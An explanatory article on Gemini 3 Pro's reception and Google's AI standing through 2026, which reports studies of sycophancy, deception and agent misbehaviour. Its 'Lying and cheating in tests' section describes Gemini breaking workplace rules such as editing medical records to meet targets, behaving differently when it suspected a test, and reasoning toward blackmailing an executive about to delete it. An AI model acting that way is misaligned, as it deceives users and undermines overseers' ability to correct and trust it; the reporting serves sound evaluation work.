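Many users liked the model's manner and praised its fiction and jokes. Mowshowitz rated its comic essay comparing robber barons to walruses as above average for a human writer. Several users found the model terse and direct, without the forced friendliness they disliked in ChatGPT.

Anca Dragan, who helps lead the later stages of training at Google DeepMind, said she most liked that the model told her what she needed to hear "instead of just cheering me on". Nathan Labenz, a podcast host, used a preview to help him understand his son's cancer diagnosis and treatment. He found it extremely knowledgeable and "not afraid to tell you when you're wrong", though he still checked advanced reasoning against GPT-5 Pro. Another user, Stephen Bank, reported that it called his amateur code "world class".

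Dragan helped build the model, and all three gave only impressions. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tried to measure the trait by sending eight Gemini models 350 prompts that invited flattery or agreement with something false. When one prompt claimed the user had invented a colour called "Blellow" and demanded to hear that it was a breakthrough, one of the models replied, "You are a visionary."

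Keough scored the answers from 1 (neutral or suitably critical) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement). On demands for praise, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.15, Gemini 3 Pro 3.19 and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.77. Dragan and Bank could both be right, since Gemini 3 Pro flattered people less than its predecessor but still did so a good deal. Across all eight models, an instruction to put truth before agreement cut the average on these prompts from 3.27 to 1.28.

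The exact scores are shaky. Keough used Gemini 3 Pro to judge answers, including its own, and checked its judgments against those of five human raters, including himself and three family members. Judgments by DeepSeek V3, another company's model, broadly agreed on a sample but were more lenient. The study also includes no GPT or Claude models, and it doesn't test whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, the behaviour that "no spine" best describes.

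In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without any trick to get around its safeguards. The newest GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. This finding concerns obedience rather than honesty, since a model can write propaganda on request without deceiving the person who asked for it.

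### Lying and cheating in tests

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, ranked Gemini behind GPT, Claude and Grok on safety. The centre's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains the ranking. The centre averaged the results of six tests into a risk index, on which Claude Opus 4.5 came first and Gemini 3 Pro ninth. It ran every test itself, so the models faced the same conditions.

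Only three of the six tests concern honesty. One compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, one checks for strategic deception in text adventures, and MASK checks whether pressure can make a model state something it does not believe. The others cover dangerous biology questions, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and harmful actions in games. A poor average across the six therefore doesn't show that the model is dishonest.

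MASK comes closest to testing for lies, because it separates what a model believes from what it says. *Lies We Can See* (2026) gives scores of about 48 for two smaller relatives, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while GPT-5 scored high. The two Gemini models were also the best of 12 at playing the impostor in a game of hidden identities. Gemini 3 Pro looked better in AI Diplomacy, in which models play a board game of alliances. It took first place with a betrayal rate of 11%, compared with 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But betrayal is a legitimate move in that game, so the lower rate may reflect better strategy more than better character.

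The worst results come from tests of Gemini as an agent. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 workplace scenarios in which a model can reach its target only by breaking a rule. In one, it must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify, and it can edit the medical records. Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the model to reach the target and one that only states the target. Gemini 3 Pro deliberately broke the rules in 55.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.1 and 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.5.

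Gemini 3.1 Pro's violation rate was 43.8%. With only 40 scenarios, the drop could be due to chance, but its violations were also less severe on average, by too much for chance to explain. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the violations either, because when Li and colleagues later asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge its own 35 bad runs, it called 31 of them unethical.

Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* offers a partial explanation. It covers the same scenarios and two other tests, and draws on Gemini's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. Gemini often recognised that a situation was artificial. It behaved better than usual when it took the situation for a trap or a safety test, but worse when it took it for a puzzle or a role-play. In a scenario where an executive called Kyle is about to delete the AI, Gemini reasoned that the solution to the "puzzle" was "undeniably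 blackmailing Kyle".

The team also found faults in Li and colleagues' test software, which did not pass a model's earlier reasoning back to it between steps. After the team fixed these, Gemini still misbehaved far more than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which reliably refused to act unethically. Google DeepMind doesn't claim to have shown that reading the test as a puzzle causes the bad behaviour, and it accepts that a model with this habit might do the same during real work. Blair's newsletter makes that worry more concrete, because there Gemini 3 Pro mistook a real job for fiction.

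## Whether Google had pulled ahead, and what happened in 2026

Many commentators concluded in November 2025 that Google had pulled ahead in AI, but they did not all mean the same thing. The narrowest claim was that Google now had the best publicly available model, and the launch scores mostly supported it. Others meant that Google was improving fastest, had the most users, or had become the company most likely to build human-level AI first.

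A company can be ahead in one of these ways and behind in another. At the launch, Google reported 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app, while OpenAI had recently reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT. Google's reach looks much larger if it includes the AI-written summaries in Search, which over two billion people saw each month, but most of them had come to search the web. Model rankings can test the narrow claim and, over several releases, the claim about speed, but they are poor evidence about who will build human-level AI.

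### The forecast of 2023

Analysts had predicted before that Google would overtake its rivals. In August 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest public model, Patel and Nishball (2023) forecast in *Google Gemini Eats The World* that Google would use five times GPT-4's training computation by the end of the year, and they saw a clear path to 20 times by the end of 2024. Writing for SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, they based the forecast on Google's supply of its own AI chips, called TPUs. They left open whether Google would dare to release the models.

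Business Insider's *AI bros are at war* (2023) summarizes SemiAnalysis's argument as Google winning because it had the most top chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed the argument, joking in a post quoted by BeInCrypto that Google had got SemiAnalysis to publish its "internal marketing/recruiting chart".

The forecast was too high. Google announced the first Gemini models in December 2023 and released the largest, Gemini Ultra, two months later. Epoch AI has estimated that training Ultra took a little over twice as much computation as training GPT-4, though neither Google nor OpenAI has published its figure. Ultra performed roughly as well as GPT-4. When Gemini 3 Pro came out in 2025, Fast Company Middle East wrote that OpenAI's models had spent the most time at the top of the benchmark rankings.

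### Verdicts and odds in late 2025

This time the judgment that Google led was based on completed tests. The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race* based its headline on the findings of Artificial Analysis, which had early access to Gemini 3 Pro and ranked it first on its index. Google charged $12 per million output tokens, compared with OpenAI's $10.

Altman took Google more seriously than he had in 2023. In a memo to staff that leaked during launch week, he warned that the mood would be rough for a while and that Google's progress could cause OpenAI temporary economic trouble. In early December he declared a "code red", delaying work on advertising and other products so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT. The memos are good evidence that OpenAI feared losing customers, but weaker evidence that Google's research was ahead.

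The prediction market Kalshi offered a contract on the best AI of 2025. Its contracts pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 75 cents implies a chance of about 75%. This one settled on the LMArena ranking, so traders were betting on which model anonymous voters would prefer at the end of the year, which isn't necessarily the most capable one.

*Best AI at the End of 2025?* (Molly, 2025) reports that Gemini's implied chance rose from roughly 40% in August to more than 75% in December. The post, on a software vendor's blog, isn't careful, as it has Gemini 3 Pro leading the ranking since March, eight months before the model came out. Its ranking for 21 December puts Gemini 3 Pro 13 points ahead of Grok 4.1. Google was still first at the end of the year, but one correct favourite can't show whether the 75% estimate was accurate.

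### Why the lead might last, and why it might not

Optimists pointed first to Google's resources. Google designs its own chips, so it depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do, and its advertising profits could pay for a lot of chips. It also has huge amounts of data, including YouTube's videos, and can offer a new model to billions of people on the day it launches.

Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, added a technical reason, saying that the gain from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was as big between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 as any the team had seen, and that he saw no limit ahead. If he was right, a company that could afford larger training runs would keep getting better models from them. Google did not publish the measurements outsiders would need to check his claim.

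Sceptics doubted that Google would use these advantages well. Its models were weaker as coding agents, which write, run and correct programs over many steps, and coding was becoming one of the most valuable uses of AI. The company also had a reputation for moving slowly. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but did not release it for fear of disrupting its core business. The benchmark lead had also passed between companies several times during 2025.

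Measures of real work gave the sceptics some support even at launch. In GDPval, experts compare a model's work on occupational tasks with a professional's, without knowing which is which. Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro at 40%, so the professional's version was at least as good in most comparisons. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that a model completes well enough for a client to accept. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2%, a gap too small to rank them. The best score in Epoch AI's listing has since reached 41%.

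In December 2025, Epoch AI used its index of general benchmarks to predict METR's time horizons for software tasks, Aigazine reports. It predicted 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's measurements put Gemini 3 Pro last of the three instead of first, at 3 hours 44 minutes, compared with around five hours for Opus 4.5 and around six for GPT-5.2.

METR's estimates have wide margins of error, but Gemini's drop from first to last fits the complaint about coding agents. Gemini 3 Pro was better at answering hard questions than at staying on a long programming task, and an index made largely of hard questions overstated how well it would do on such tasks.

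### From first place to Flash models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, six days after Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic reported that the model scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, the only benchmark in Google's launch table on which Gemini had not come first. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Google kept its place in LMArena's user-voted rankings, and in February 2026 it returned to the top of the Artificial Analysis index with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

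That lead didn't last either. By April, Gemini 3.1 Pro was sharing first place with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. OpenAI and Anthropic then released stronger models, and Google did not match them for about six months.

Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March, about four months after launching it. The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan, who builds Gemini into his own software, called the sudden withdrawal "annoying and irresponsible" in *Maybe the G in AGI stands for Gemini* (2026), because a replacement with better benchmark scores can still be worse at the job someone relied on the old model for. He otherwise preferred Gemini for its speed, price and ability with images. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI were tuning their models heavily for coding while Google kept building a more general one, which would make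 Google's weakness in coding partly a choice.

For more than seven months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google released only models from its smaller, faster and cheaper Flash line, or even smaller models. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, remarked that Google no longer had a public frontier model, only a very good Flash one. In a mid-year forecasting question, FutureSearch listed scores on Epoch AI's index of 161 for Claude Fable 5, 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro, 156 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 155 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5 scores 150 on this index and Gemini 3 Pro 153, so Google had fallen behind, but not by much.

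The question was how Gemini 3.5 Pro would score within 60 days of its release, but Google never released it. Kan and colleagues, who also write for SemiAnalysis, report that the company silently cancelled the model and began promoting Gemini 4 instead.

Their article came out on 7 August 2026, two days after Google replaced the leadership of Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, handed day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Vinyals left with Jeff Dean, another of Gemini's leaders, to join Dean's new company. Kan and colleagues called Gemini 3 Pro "the peak", placed Gemini eighth or ninth in the industry, and wrote that Google's odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". They also thought Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI would probably overtake Google by the end of the year.

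The chips were central to their argument, as they had been in 2023, but now they counted against Google. SemiAnalysis estimated that more than a fifth of all TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, which already rents hundreds of thousands of others. Google's chips help Gemini only if they are used for Gemini, and Google's cloud division was earning far more by selling computing power to Gemini's competitors. Kan and colleagues considered whether new leaders would make a fresh start, but rejected the idea because they blamed Google's slow and timid culture, which they thought a change of leaders would not fix.

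### The return with Gemini 4

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon less than eight weeks later. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives it 53 on the firm's index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. At first only selected users had access. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced the general release on 13 October. Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, which Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described as the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February, though Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were still ahead.

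On 28 October Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranks it first on a revised version of the index, with 59 points, one or two more than its nearest rivals. It was also open only to selected users at first, so although Google had the highest-ranked model that day, it did not have the best one available to the public. Souissi's *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (2026) reports that in the first week of November Carbon led both that index and the voters' ranking at LMArena, now called Arena.

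Carbon lost first place on the index in less than three weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), dated 18 November, covers Neon, Google's fourth new model in seven weeks. Neon scored 61, one point above Carbon, but Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra already had higher scores.

Two more rankings come from Arena. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports the text ranking, and 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, also covers the one for agents. Google's position in late November depends on which of the three a reader consults:

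| Ranking | Basis | First place | Google's best place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Scores on a set of difficult tests | Claude Fable 5.2 | Third (Neon) |
| Arena, text | Votes between two anonymous answers | Gemini 4 Carbon | First, second and third |
| Arena, agents | Performance on users' multi-step tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | Second (Neon) |

Google does best in the text ranking, but that ranking separates strong models poorly. Carbon led Claude Fable 5.2 by 24 points, so voters would prefer its answer about 53 times in 100. Fable 5.2 was tied with Claude Opus 4.6, a model nine months older. Voters may not be able to tell from everyday questions which model is more capable. The index and the agent ranking are better guides to difficult work, and they put Google just behind Anthropic. Google is therefore one of three companies at the front as December begins, but it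 does not have a general lead.

Epoch AI's index ranked Gemini 3 Pro first at its release and now lists it 55th of 240.

### Which predictions held up

The claim that Google had the best public model was defensible in November 2025, at least outside coding. The prediction that Google would stay ahead failed within months. The opposite prediction also failed when Carbon reached first place, less than twelve weeks after Kan and colleagues put the odds at zero. Their forecast about Meta and SpaceXAI still has a few weeks left, but in mid-November neither company had a model in the top three of the Artificial Analysis index, and Meta's best model was fourth on Arena, behind three Google models.

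Dylan Patel co-wrote both SemiAnalysis forecasts, the one that said Google would easily beat GPT-4 and the one that wrote Google off. Both forecasts of model quality were based on chip supply, and both were too confident. Computing power matters a great deal, but Google had plenty of it during the months when it fell behind, and it caught up while selling chips to a rival.

The argument from cash looks weaker than it did in 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had free cash flow (the money left after running the business and paying for equipment) of about minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 虎嗅网 reports. It was negative for the second quarter in a row because Alphabet had spent $51.4 billion on investment. Alphabet is no longer funding this investment out of spare cash, though it can still borrow and its cloud division is growing quickly.

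The sceptics were right about coding for most of the year. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 4% of Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work, while Argon solved 57%. By November, Neon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, against 58 for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and cost roughly half as much per task or less. Google also reversed its models' tendency to guess. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, compared with 50% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3 Pro's rate had been 88%, but on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's test.

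The sceptics' most accurate prediction was that leads would be short. Even on Arena, where Google has done best, Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on 27 September and lost it to Argon four days later, according to 杨.
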